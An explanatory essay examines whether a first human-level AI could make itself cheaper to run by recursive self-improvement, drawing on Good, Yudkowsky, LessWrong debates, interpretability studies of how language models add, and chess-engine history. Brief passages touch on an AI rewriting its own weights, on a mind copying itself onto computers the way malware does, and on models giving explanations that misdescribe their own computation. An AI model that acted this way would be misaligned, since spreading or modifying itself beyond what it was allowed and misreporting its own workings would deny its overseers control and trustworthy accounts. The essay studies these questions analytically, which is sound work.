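# Could the first human-level AI rewrite itself to run on cheaper hardware?

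## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system improves itself and so becomes better at making the next improvement. Writers on artificial intelligence have discussed it since the 1960s, mostly asking whether a machine could make itself more intelligent this way. A narrower version of the idea concerns cost. The first program to think as well as a person will probably be inefficient and need a very large, expensive computer. That program could then look for ways to do the same thinking with less computation, helped by exact memory, fast arithmetic and access to its own workings. If it found them, human-level thought would run on much cheaper hardware, perhaps soon after it was first achieved.

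The argument requires human-level AI, meaning a program that can do the intellectual work a capable person can do, including AI research. Popular accounts often call such a program "sentient", a word philosophers usually keep for beings that can feel, but the argument doesn't require feeling. If a program cuts its own running costs by nine tenths, the saving is the same whether or not it feels anything. The literature mostly makes the same distinction between ability and inner life. *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft*, a text from the discussion forum LessWrong, defines "digital intelligence" by a human-level general capacity to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) worked out when a program could legitimately use the word "I", and added that passing his test would not settle whether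 the program was conscious.

### Some terms

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem. Two algorithms can give the same answer but use very different amounts of computation. To find a name in an alphabetical list of a million, a program can read from the top, which may take a million comparisons. It can also check the middle name, discard the half of the list that cannot contain the name it wants, and repeat, which takes about 20. Brute force means trying very many possibilities, using a lot of computation. A heuristic is a rule or learned judgement that finds a good answer while examining far fewer possibilities, usually at some risk of missing the best answer. A chess player who dismisses most legal moves at a glance is using heuristics.

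The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single step of arithmetic. FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs done per second. AI companies run their systems on accelerator chips, which do a great many of them at once.

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learns in training, and a large model has many billions of them. The code that runs the network is short by comparison, and reading it reveals little about what the network will do. The model is often surrounded by a scaffold, which is ordinary code that gives it tools, memory and a procedure to follow. Training compute is the computation used to build a model, mostly by adjusting its weights, and inference compute is the computation used each time the model runs. A company pays for training once per model and for inference every time somebody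 uses it.

The argument concerns software progress, which means getting the same result from fewer FLOP, or a better result from the same number, through better algorithms, data and code. Hardware progress means getting more FLOP for the same money. The argument focuses on software because a program can change it on the computer it already has, while better chips have to be manufactured.

### Six premises

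1. The first human-level program will use much more computation than the task requires.
2. It can use its computer's exact memory and fast arithmetic in its own thinking.
3. It can inspect and change whatever produces that thinking: its code, its scaffold, its weights, or the process that trains them.
4. Cheaper methods of thinking exist, and the program can find them.
5. Each gain helps it to find the next one.
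6. The whole process is quick, taking perhaps weeks or months where unaided human researchers would have taken many years.

Premises 1 to 4 together imply only a single saving, in which a costly program becomes a cheap one and may then stop improving. Premise 5 adds that this saving leads to further savings. Premise 6 concerns only how quickly they follow, and somebody could accept the first five premises while expecting the process to take thirty years. If premise 5 or 6 is false, the argument can still support an important conclusion, because a single thousandfold fall in the price of human-level thought would matter a good deal even without further improvement.

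Premise 1 is hard to check because "more than the task requires" compares the program with the best possible method, which nobody knows. A program may look inefficient compared with a human brain, or with what engineers expect to achieve in five years, but both comparisons are indirect. Premise 4 is a stronger claim than premise 1, since a more efficient method could exist even if a mind of roughly human ability couldn't find it.

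The argument also implicitly assumes that developers will have left large savings for the program to find quickly. Developers pay for the computation, so they have every reason to reduce it before the program reaches human level. They would have to leave large savings either because they were in a hurry to get something working or because the savings lie where people are bad at looking. If the developers find the savings themselves, human-level AI still becomes cheap, but without self-improvement.

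Finally, making a program cheaper to run is different from making it more intelligent. J. S. Hall observed that even if a human could build an artificial mind at the human level, and that mind could build another at the same level, it would not follow that either the human or the machine could improve itself without limit. The cost version of the argument partly avoids this objection, because it requires the program only to do the same thinking for less money. But the objection still applies to premise 5, which requires the savings to continue.

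### A program that needs a thousand chips

Suppose the first human-level program needs 1,000 accelerator chips to run at a useful speed, and each chip does 10^15 FLOP/s, so the program uses 10^18 FLOP/s. The program then finds a method of thinking that needs a tenth of the computation, so it can run on 100 chips. A second tenfold reduction brings it to 10 chips, and a third brings it to one, where it does the same work as before on 10^15 FLOP/s.

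The owner can now switch off 999 chips and run the program on the one that remains. Or the owner can keep the whole cluster and run 1,000 copies. It is tempting to add these up, as though the program had become a thousand times cheaper and also a thousand times more numerous, but they are two ways of spending one gain. The number of copies equals the number of chips divided by the chips that each copy needs:

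copies = chips available ÷ chips per copy

The three savings changed only the number of chips each copy needs, from 1,000 to 1. The owner can run one copy on 1 chip or use all 1,000 chips to run 1,000 copies. The owner can also run 50 copies on 50 chips and sell the other 950, but no choice gives a millionfold gain.

The choice matters for premise 5, though. Running a thousand copies on the original cluster puts a thousand times as much effort into the next improvement as went into the last, whereas moving to a single chip adds no effort. The copies can also start at once because the chips are already there. This situation, in which far more computing power exists than the best software would need, is called a hardware overhang. The extra effort may achieve less than its size suggests, because the copies all have the same ability and probably the same blind spots. The writer Eryk Salvaggio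 (2026) makes this point about current systems in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. He says that AI agents run as many instances of the same training, and argues that recursive amplification needs diversity in its input.

The example also simplifies real engineering. Savings multiply only when each one applies to all the remaining computation. If a tenfold reduction applies to only half of the program's computation, the total falls from 1 to 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, which is less than a twofold gain. Memory can also limit the savings. If the weights fill the memory of eight chips, more efficient arithmetic alone will not let the program run on one. All of these savings are in inference, and the training run that produced the program may have needed a far larger cluster. Reducing the hardware needed to run the finished program does not by itself reduce the hardware needed to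 train the next one.

### Where the idea came from

The recursive step is usually credited to the mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, though most writers date it to 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This argument is a short version of premise 5, and it includes no premise about waste.

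In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he declined to guess what principles later machines, designed by machines, would use. In a passage collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he gave machines the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation and people the advantage in imagination, which is close to premise 2. In another, he allowed that computers might pulse a million times faster than the brain but still thought an ultraintelligent machine would have to do an enormous number of things in parallel. He also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century.

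Good did not say how the machine would redesign itself. Yudkowsky proposed a "seed AI", a program built from the start to modify itself. The term appears in his September 1998 mailing-list announcement *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*, which gives "The Art of Seed AIs" as an alternative title for the work. In a November 1999 message, he said he had invented the term. The message was part of a thread that defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) wanted a seed AI by 2010. It would start out "dumber than human", redesign itself to be more intelligent, and use the added intelligence to redesign itself again. He gave Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat whose heuristics could modify themselves, as the best existing example.

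Premise 5 depends on a distinction Yudkowsky drew in his 2002 paper between weak and strong self-improvement. In weak self-improvement, a constant improver works on a growing store of material. His example is human culture, in which knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire but people's brains stay much the same. In strong self-improvement, the gains feed back into the improver itself. He did not think this guaranteed a fast start. He expected the human programmers to do nearly all of the useful work in the early stages, and he warned against using the exponential growth of human culture to predict the speed of a process whose improver begins weak and changes as it goes.

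The cost argument starts with a human-level AI on an oversized computer, whereas Good's machine starts far above human ability and Yudkowsky's seed starts below it. The argument also inherits a difficulty from the seed AI picture, because "its own source code" naturally describes a program written by hand but poorly describes a neural network. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. A program might edit its scaffold, adjust its weights, or design and train a different model to replace it. Any of these would satisfy the cost argument, provided that the result thinks as well at lower cost.

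### The dispute in miniature

A short exchange on LessWrong in 2014 contains most of the later disagreement. In *The first AI probably won't be very smart*, forum user jpaulson (2014) claimed that the first human-level AIs were unlikely to undergo an intelligence explosion, and gave three reasons.

The first was slow hardware. The brain has about 86 billion neurons and trillions of connections. One of the largest computers of the time had needed 40 minutes to simulate one second of brain activity, so an AI running on such a simulation would think 2,400 times slower than a person. A commenter pointed out that the simulation had covered only 1% of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Scaling up to the whole neocortex would make the AI 240,000 times slower than a person.

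Several commenters replied that simulating a brain is the wrong measure. Simulating a processor transistor by transistor takes far more computing power than running the same program directly, and copying a brain neuron by neuron may be wasteful in the same way. One added that the brain's own methods are unlikely to be the best available, since a person needs minutes to multiply 3,967,274 by 18,574,819 despite the brain's computing power. But jpaulson considered this a bold claim about algorithms that nobody understood. He expected the first human-level AI to need a lot of computing power, because every program that looked at all intelligent had needed it, including the chess computer Deep Blue and the quiz-playing system Watson. One opponent held that computing power was much less of a barrier than understanding how intelligence works, and another thought it possible that an AI could outdo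 people at physics while using much less computing power than they do. They disagreed with him about premise 4, whether a shortcut existed. If the builders found the shortcut first, premise 1 would fail.

Part of this disagreement was about what "human-level" means. One commenter argued that a human-level AI would by definition think at human speed, and that better chips alone would double its speed in 18 months. In reply, jpaulson said he expected human-level thought to arrive first at a hundredth of human speed. The first commenter would not have called that human-level, since nobody could hold a conversation with it.

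The second objection was that a program able to read its own source code cannot necessarily improve it. People can buy a copy of their own DNA sequence for a few thousand dollars, and nobody has used one to become a genius. The commenters found three faults in this comparison. First, DNA is not the program of the mind; one of them called it the source code of the robot that builds the brain. Second, what matters is being able to write as well as read, and people cannot write to their own brains. Third, it takes years to find out whether an altered gene produced a cleverer child, while a program can be compiled and run in a short time. Elsewhere in the thread, however, jpaulson described the output of machine learning as basically a black box. This partly answers the commenters, because a program that can edit such an object freely may still not know what to edit.

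His third objection was that self-improvement does not work like compound interest. An AI that has one good idea for improving itself today may not have another tomorrow, and the remaining ideas get harder as it uses up the easy ones. One commenter, who had argued at length against the first two objections, called this the best of the three and thought it was hard to say much either way. Another said the outcome depends on whether the AI uses up the easy improvements faster than its growing intelligence makes harder ones feasible, and did not think the answer was obvious. A third agreed with jpaulson, and said that computing power grew enormously in the forty years after the 1960s while the fundamentals of computer science advanced rather little, perhaps because some problems get exponentially harder.

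One participant expected an intelligence explosion to take years and probably decades, arguing that the first human-level AI would already be using all of its computer's speed to reach human level. Another replied that many people on the forum considered an explosion lasting years quite plausible, and that their worries about badly designed AI did not depend on a faster explosion.

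## Can a program use the exact memory and fast arithmetic of the computer it runs on?

A pocket calculator adds exactly because an engineer wired its keys to an adding circuit. Premise 2 assumes that a human-level AI could use its own computer's circuits and storage in much the same way, handing over parts of its thinking to hardware that does them perfectly with very little computation. The computer has exact memory and fast arithmetic, but a mind running on it might not be able to use them, and writers disagreed about this long before language models existed.

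### Which advantages save computation?

In the last part of his 2002 paper, Yudkowsky wrote that existing computer programs have four definite advantages over people. They can repeat a task without boredom, perform long tasks without lapses of attention or an overflowing short-term memory, and run sequences of simple steps far faster than neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second. Human programmers can also reconfigure them completely. He warned that these advantages would not necessarily carry over to a real AI, which he thought was no more a computer program than a person is a cell.

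Yudkowsky gave a longer list of advantages that artificial minds would probably have. An AI might have a sense for code, as people have sight for objects, and might run routine thoughts through simplified, faster processes. It could absorb new hardware and share memories and skills directly with other AIs. Its hardware would be good at high-precision calculation and at keeping perfect records. Yudkowsky even imagined an AI building ordinary programs into its deliberation, as if the chess champion Garry Kasparov could write search routines that fed his intuitive view of the board. This is the most ambitious version of premise 2. But Yudkowsky also listed some human advantages, and one of them matters for cost. Neurons have built-in support for recognising and completing patterns, which a computer might need enormous amounts of computation to imitate.

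Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, discussed similar advantages and added copying. Another copy of a digital mind requires only the hardware to run it, whereas a child takes two or three decades to become capable of productive work. Sotala also gave more weight to new mental modules, which are parts of a mind that specialise in one kind of information. Many problems that are intractable in general are easy for an algorithm that exploits the regularities of a special case.

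Most of these advantages do nothing to make thinking cheaper:

| Advantage | Effect on the computation needed for the same thinking |
| --- | --- |
| Faster sequential steps | None. The same steps finish sooner. |
| More processors | None. The program does more at once and uses more computation. |
| Copying | None. Each copy costs as much to run as the original. |
| Sharing skills | Saves on learning a skill again, but using it costs the same. |
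| Better algorithms | Lower. |
| Specialised modules | Lower, for the problems the module handles. |
| Exact calculation and records | Lower, if the thinking has access to them. |

Serial speed can still be valuable. Sotala pointed out that a mind running 10% faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month each year. But it performs as many operations in a year as a slower mind would in thirteen months, and its owner pays for all of them. Copying doesn't reduce the computation each mind needs either. Sotala estimated that a mind able to take over as many computers as the best malware of the day could make 12,000 copies of itself, assuming that each copy needed 10^13 FLOP/s and that personal computers had become a hundred times more powerful.

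Better algorithms reduce the computation a task needs, sometimes by a lot. Sotala cited a US government advisory report on a production-planning benchmark, where better algorithms contributed a speedup of roughly 43,000 times between 1988 and 2003 and better hardware only about 1,000 times. But people found those algorithms without exact memories or fast arithmetic in their own heads, so the part of premise 2 about direct access to the computer's exact memory and fast arithmetic needs its own evidence.

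### Hofstadter's objection

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a thinking computer might not be able to add fast, because the thinking program might lack access to the hardware's arithmetic. He compared this to the human brain. A person's neurons perform elaborate calculations all the time, but nobody can use them directly to add up a grocery bill, because people think with ideas, which have no access to the neurons that produce them.

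Hofstadter saw no reason why an intelligent program should do arithmetic as fast as the computer it runs on. The computer would store the number 2 as a couple of bits, but the program would think of 2 as people do, with associations such as pairs, even numbers and the dots on a domino. Carrying these associations through every sum would make it slow. He also considered giving the program a calculator. The calculator would be reliable but understand nothing, and the program could still make mistakes, as a person using a calculator does, so the two together could get the wrong answer.

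His speculation about chess, in the same list, was wrong. He expected that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might be too bored with the game to play. The computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Deep Blue had thoroughly disproved this. But Deep Blue doesn't contradict what Hofstadter wrote about adding, because it had the computer's exact machinery but did not think. Davis noted that it could not answer whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one, although it always kept bishops on squares of the same color.

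### How language models add

Language models allow a better test, since they can answer questions about numbers in ordinary language and also run on chips that do exact arithmetic. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. As a rule of thumb, each token takes two arithmetic operations per weight, so a model with 7 billion weights uses about 14 billion operations to produce the token "95" when asked for 36 + 59. Those operations multiply and add weights and internal signals. The sum comes from their combined result, and none of them adds 36 and 59 directly.

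Researchers disagree about how the ability to add emerges in language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the rough size of the total. The other handled only the last digits, using what was in effect a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The two results combined to give 95.

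*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) presents evidence, checked by intervening on the circuits, that models have separate circuits for different digit positions. It also describes rival accounts, including one on which models mainly recognise patterns of symbols and do not really calculate. Another is the "Clock" method, which Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They suggest that a model represents numbers as points on a helix, a curve that circles round as it moves forward, and that adding resembles turning the hand of a clock. On a dial with ten marks, starting at 6 and turning 9 marks further brings the hand to 5, which is the last digit of 36 + 59. The distance along the helix represents the number's size. Models may not use any procedure for easy sums. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) attributes these to associative memory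 built up through repeated exposure, much as the answer to a simple sum just comes to a person's mind. *Modular Arithmetic* concludes that there is still no unified understanding of how models do basic arithmetic.

Children learn to add the units, carry the one, and then add the tens, so researchers have looked for the carry inside models. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of finding mechanisms in neural networks, includes such a test. It takes pairs of sums in which only one has a carry, copies internal activity from one sum into the other, and checks whether the answer changes as the schoolbook method would predict. The carry seemed to appear in the model's middle layers, but the test had probably found the tens digit of the answer, which always changed along with the carry in these pairs. The test failed completely on random pairs, where this link was absent.

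In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tested a 7-billion-weight model, Olmo 3, on sums of two, four and six digits. Simple detectors trained on the model's internal activity could read the carry, but changing the carry did not reliably change the answer. One method of swapping it produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of 64 test pairs for the finished model, and in 1.6% for a version from earlier in its training. A cruder method, which replaced whole blocks of internal activity, never produced the predicted answer. Dalton acknowledges that the experiments may have intervened in the wrong places, or that the model may spread the carry over many parts of the network. Even so, being able to read a quantity from a network doesn't show that the network uses it to calculate.

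These results support Hofstadter on access to the hardware. The models don't use the chip's adder for their sums, and some of the methods researchers have found look a lot like his thicket of associations. He was less right about speed, because a model can answer a short sum in one step, although it uses more computation than the adder would and is less exact.

### Does the model know how it adds?

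When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the textbook method of adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens. This didn't match the two paths the researchers had traced. The mismatch bears on premise 2 because a program has to find out where and how it adds before it can replace its slow adding with a fast routine.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains why such a mismatch is possible. A model produces its explanation in a separate computation after it has answered, and nothing guarantees that this computation draws on whatever produced the answer. The model may just construct a plausible story. Reading more transcripts can't show whether its explanations are accurate, because a model may also use a feature without mentioning it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) cites work in which explanations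 systematically failed to describe what had determined a model's decisions. The paper examines whether training could fix this, on the hypothesis that a model has privileged access to its own internals and so could learn to explain itself better than another model could.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues, on the other side, that models' explanations do help people predict their behaviour. In its test, an observer sees a model's answer to one question, with and without the explanation, and predicts the model's answer to a closely related question. A faithful explanation should improve the prediction. This is a sensible standard for someone who has to rely on the model, but an explanation can improve predictions while misdescribing how the model works. For example, an observer who believes that a model carries the one will correctly predict that it answers 94 to 36 + 58, even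 though the model uses a different method. A program that hopes to do its own thinking with less computation needs to know the actual method.

### Running code and keeping files

A program can also avoid relying on its internal arithmetic, most simply by writing out its working, as people do with pencil and paper. In Dalton's experiments, the finished model was 6.2 percentage points more accurate when it wrote out its steps, counting only the sums it completed both with and without them. The two earlier versions showed no statistically significant gain, though the finished model's advantage over the earliest version could also have been chance. Dalton then gave each version the working that the others had written. All three did better with the finished model's working than with either earlier version's, which means that much of the benefit came from the text itself. Blocking the finished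 model's attention to written statements about carries changed its later predictions more than blocking random statements did. Dalton couldn't reliably produce such an effect with carries inside the network.

However, writing out 200 tokens of working takes 2.8 trillion operations, at 14 billion per token, and the working can still contain a mistake. The finished model sometimes failed to stop writing, often on six-digit sums.

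The alternative is to give the model Hofstadter's calculator. Developers can put a model in a scaffold that runs any code it writes and returns the result. The computer does the sum exactly, so the model only has to write the right code. Suppose the code for a single small sum takes 30 tokens. The model then uses 420 billion operations to request an addition that the chip does in one. This is less than a sixth of the computation needed to work out the answer in 200 tokens, but 30 times the computation needed to answer from memory in one token, which is less accurate.

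The model needs far less computation per sum when one piece of code does many sums. If the same 30 tokens add a million pairs of numbers already in a file, the model uses 420,000 operations per sum, about 33,000 times fewer than if it answered each in one token. The exact routine itself takes very little computation. Most of the computation goes into writing the code and reading the result, which the model has to do only once for the whole million. Hofstadter's worry about the combination still applies, because a model that writes the wrong formula will get a million wrong answers even though the arithmetic is exact.

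Memory works in a similar way. A language model's context window is the text it can take into account at once, including the conversation so far and any documents it has been given. The computer stores this text exactly, but the window has a fixed maximum length, so on a long task the scaffold must drop or summarise older material. The model also doesn't look up a line in the window as a database would, but weighs all the earlier tokens against one another, and it may give too little weight to the one that matters. This weighing takes more computation as the text grows, because each new token must take account of every earlier one. When the session ends, the window's contents are lost unless they have been saved. The model's weights last, but they hold what it learned in training as general tendencies, from which it can recall some passages word for word and only the gist of most.

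A program can save every result it obtains in a file and read back exactly the same characters years later. But it has to save the results, keep track of what it has saved, search for it in the right words, and read it back into its window. For the 7-billion-weight model, reading 100,000 tokens takes at least 1.4 × 10^15 operations, or at least 1.4 seconds at full speed on one of the 10^15 FLOP/s chips in the earlier example. A search that picks out only the ten relevant lines takes far less computation, but the program, like a person with good notes, has to have enough information to look for the right thing.

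### How much could exact routines save?

Suppose that a program can hand over a share p of its computation to exact routines that cost almost nothing. The remaining share, 1 − p, costs as much as before. The whole is therefore cheaper by a factor of at most

1 ÷ (1 − p)

If p is 20%, the program needs 80% as much computation. If p is 50%, it needs half as much, and if p is 90%, a tenth. Going from 1,000 chips to one, as in the earlier example, would require p to be 99.9%. Making the routines faster does not help, because the formula already assumes they take no computation.

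This is the limiting case of Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing that Sotala used to explain why adding processors may not speed up a mind by much. If a fraction f of a program can run in parallel on n processors, the program runs 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/n) times as fast. As n grows, f/n approaches zero and the speedup approaches the same limit, 1 ÷ (1 − f).

Calling the routines also takes computation, which lowers the gain further. If writing the code and reading the results take a share c of the original computation, the gain is at most 1 ÷ (1 − p + c). With p at 20% and c at 5%, the maximum gain falls from 1.25 to about 1.18. If c equals p, the program saves nothing.

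So the premise depends on how much thinking exact routines could take over, and nobody has measured this for a mind of human ability. How AI researchers spend their working hours gives a rough indication. They have already handed their long sums, sorting and record-keeping to computers. They spend their days deciding which experiment to run, reading results and working out why something failed, which no calculator does. If a fifth of this remaining work were still exact, handing that fifth to exact routines would give at most a quarter more thinking for the same money.

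The share could be larger if measured in computation. An ordinary language model uses all its weights even to copy a figure from one line to the next, and some of those weights store facts that a file could hold just as well. A smaller network with good files might therefore match a larger one. It is unclear how much knowledge could be moved into files, because the facts a person knows also help them understand a question and notice what to look up. A program that moved too much might fail to open a file when it needed to.

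The assumption that developers will leave large savings behind is doubtful here, because they already give their models code and files. The first human-level AI's running cost will probably already reflect whatever these save. The AI could still improve the connection. For instance, it could call exact routines from inside its thinking, as in Yudkowsky's picture of Kasparov, instead of writing out a request each time. This would reduce c and make even tiny routines worth calling, but it would require changing the network itself.

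The value of p can also change. A task that needs judgement today may turn out to follow a rule that somebody can write down, and the program can then run the rule as ordinary code. This better method raises p, and the computer's fast arithmetic only makes the method quick to run.

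## How does a better method replace brute-force computation?

Premise 4 holds that there are methods of thinking that need less computation and that a program can find them. Chess provides a long record of how much computation better methods can save, because programmers have worked on the game since the 1950s and ratings measure how well their programs play. A player also has to imagine what might happen, judge it and choose, which at least resembles thinking.

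### The same move from far fewer positions

The simplest chess program looks ahead by brute force. It tries every legal move, every reply to each of those, and so on to a fixed depth, and gives each final position a score. Then it works backwards, assuming that White always picks the move with the highest score and Black the move with the lowest. Programmers call this minimax. If each position has 35 legal moves, a typical number, and the program looks eight half-moves ahead (four moves by each player), it has to score

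35^8 ≈ 2.25 trillion positions

Alpha-beta pruning always finds the same move as a full search, but it usually scores fewer positions. Suppose White can play A or B, and Black has three replies to each. The program scores the replies to A, from White's point of view, as +3, +5 and +4. Black would choose the +3, so A is worth +3. Black's first reply to B scores +1. The program can stop there, because Black can now hold White to +1 or less after B, whatever the other two replies are worth, and White already has +3 from A. The program has scored four positions instead of six.

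How much work the program can skip depends on the order in which it examines moves. If it had started with B, it would have had to score all three replies to B and all three replies to A to establish that A was better. The ideal program always examines the best move first, whichever player's turn it is.

With ideal ordering, the program has to establish two things about the score it reports. To show that White can get at least that much, it follows one move at each of White's four turns but all 35 replies at each of Black's, which comes to 35^4, or about 1.5 million positions. To show that Black can hold White to that much, it does the reverse, for another 35^4. One line of play belongs to both sets, so the total is

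2 × 35^4 − 1 = 3,001,249 positions

The pruned search examines about 750,000 times fewer positions than the full search's 2.25 trillion and gives exactly the same answer. At 200 million positions a second, the full search would take just over three hours and the pruned search 15 milliseconds.

No program can order moves ideally, since it would have to know the best moves before searching for them. With the worst ordering, pruning saves nothing, and with random ordering the count falls very roughly to 35^6, or 1.8 billion. Chess programs do much better than random by guessing which moves are good. They try captures early, along with moves that worked in similar positions, and they use a shallow search to order the moves for a deeper one. So most of the saving comes from heuristics, but a bad guess slows the search without changing the answer. Other shortcuts can change the answer. For example,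 many programs search the moves at the end of their list less deeply, so they can miss a strong move that looked poor.

The computer scientist John McCarthy invented alpha-beta after meeting Alex Bernstein at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop. Bernstein was writing a chess program at IBM, and McCarthy recommended alpha-beta to him, but Bernstein was unconvinced.

### Better judgement instead of more search

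Pruning reduces the number of positions a program has to score, but the program still has to score the remaining ones well. If its scoring doesn't detect that a king is in danger, the program has to search until the king is lost. A program that scores positions more accurately can stop searching earlier.

For most of the history of computer chess, people wrote the scoring rules by hand. The free program Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, used rules based on chess concepts, which its developers tuned with an automated testing system. It now uses a small neural network instead. According to Stockfish's documentation, quoted in the Lichess forum post *SF wiki exploration*, the handwritten scoring was about 250 Elo points weaker, and the developers removed it in August 2023. Elo is the standard rating scale in chess. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger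 player's expected share of the points is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 250 points therefore gives about 81%.

This can be roughly converted into computation. Doubling the number of positions an engine searches makes it stronger, but each doubling adds less. One strong engine gained 237 points when it went from 8,000 positions to 16,000, but only 79 when it went from about 2 million to 4 million. If a doubling adds 70 points, a gain of 250 points equals about three and a half doublings, or about 12 times the computation.

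### New chess programs on old computers

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, according to a programmer's blog post, Coding Horror's *Chess*. Modern engines play far better than Deep Blue, but *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* gives 9.2 million positions a second, less than a twentieth as many, for a machine used to rate them. Positions per second is a crude measure, though, because Deep Blue had custom chess chips and engines do different amounts of work on each position.

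Slowing down a modern program is more informative. The LessWrong user hippke did this with Stockfish 8 in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) and described the results again in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. Stockfish 8 played at about 3,400 Elo under tournament conditions. With its computation cut to the level of a 300 MHz Pentium II, a desktop processor from 1997, it still played at about 3,000. Hippke estimated that it would fall to Kasparov's level on a 100 MHz 486, which people could buy in 1994. By his estimate, the hardware to beat Kasparov was on sale about ten years before anyone had the software to do it without a supercomputer, a hardware overhang of two to three orders of magnitude of computation.

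The figure for the 486 is an extrapolation, and hippke allowed for several small errors. A 1994 machine would have had less memory than the test assumed, and matches between versions of one engine tend to exaggerate differences in strength. Deep Blue is also an uncertain reference point. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* notes that winning the 1997 match doesn't show that Deep Blue was stronger than Kasparov overall. On the Swedish rating list it cites, no engine passed the highest human rating until 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 against Kasparov's 2851. This uncertainty matters little for the slowed-down Stockfish, because its rating of 3,000 is above Kasparov's too.

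*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports the reverse experiment, in which the old engine Rebel 6 played Stockfish on a modern machine. Stockfish won all 1,000 matches, so better hardware alone did not make the old program competitive, although a total defeat can't show how far behind it was.

Hippke found one exception to this pattern. Engines built around large neural networks lose more strength on slow hardware than classical engines do. A method that saves computation on a modern chip may therefore be a poor choice for the cheap computer the program is meant to end up on.

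### Chess without search

A network can also learn to evaluate chess moves without looking ahead. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position, with 50 milliseconds per move. Scoring these 15.3 billion moves would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. The researchers then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the scores.

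The largest chess model had 270 million weights. It predicted the chance of winning after each legal move and played the move with the highest prediction, without trying out any replies. In fast games against people on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. It also found the whole solution to 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles began from a position in its training data, so it had not simply memorised the answers.

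The network's rating against other programs on Lichess was only 2299, while its teacher's was 2713. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. People tend to resign lost games, while programs play on. The ratings of people and programs may not be comparable, and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

Playing without search does not necessarily take less computation. Scoring 30 legal moves takes about 1.3 trillion operations, at two operations per weight per token and 79 tokens to describe a position and a move. Stockfish may well do fewer in a second and a half on an ordinary processor. Ruoss and colleagues describe their models as impractically slow, and expected them to do badly in computer tournaments that limit computation.

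Their tests of Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally combines a neural network with search, show a clearer reduction in computation. They played it with and without search in a tournament with its own rating scale. The number of network runs per move is approximate.

| Player | Network runs per move | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leela, network's first choice | 1 | 2292 | 88.6% |
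| Leela, network scores each legal move | 30 | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, with search | 400 | 2858 | 99.6% |
| 270-million-weight transformer | 30 | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | not comparable | 2711 | 99.8% |

Without search, Leela uses about 1/400 of the computation and still plays well. But its rating drops by 566 Elo points, which means its expected score against the version with search is only about 4%.

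Later networks are better. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, introduced a transformer designed around the chessboard. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that versions comparable in size to theirs play better with less computation. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes BT4, a more recent Leela network, as playing at grandmaster level without search. BT4 won all five games against a human rated above 2100, which is well below grandmaster strength. The best engines still search. On the rating list cited in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), Stockfish was rated 3652 and Leela 3444 in April 2026.

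### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains a low-compute model to give directly the answers that a high-compute method has worked out. The developer runs the high-compute method on many questions, adjusts the low-compute model's weights until its answers come close, and then tests it on new questions. Recording more than the final answer helps. In chess experiments by Ruoss and colleagues, a small network that learned the score of every legal move solved 83.3% of puzzles, against 65.7% for one that learned only the best move. Further tests suggested that this was largely because scoring every move gives many more examples from the same games.

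The same could apply to the language model that needed 200 tokens of working to do a sum. If a developer trains it on many such answers without the working, it may learn to give them in one token. Ruoss and colleagues consider a model trained this way unlikely to do much better than its teacher. That limit doesn't prevent it from saving computation, but it matters for premise 5.

Engines such as AlphaZero and Leela surpass the teacher by repeating the process. The network proposes promising moves, a search guided by them finds better ones, and training adjusts the network to propose those instead. The improved network then guides a better search. The program supplies its own teacher, but it can use the rules of chess to determine, with certainty and almost no computation, who won each game.

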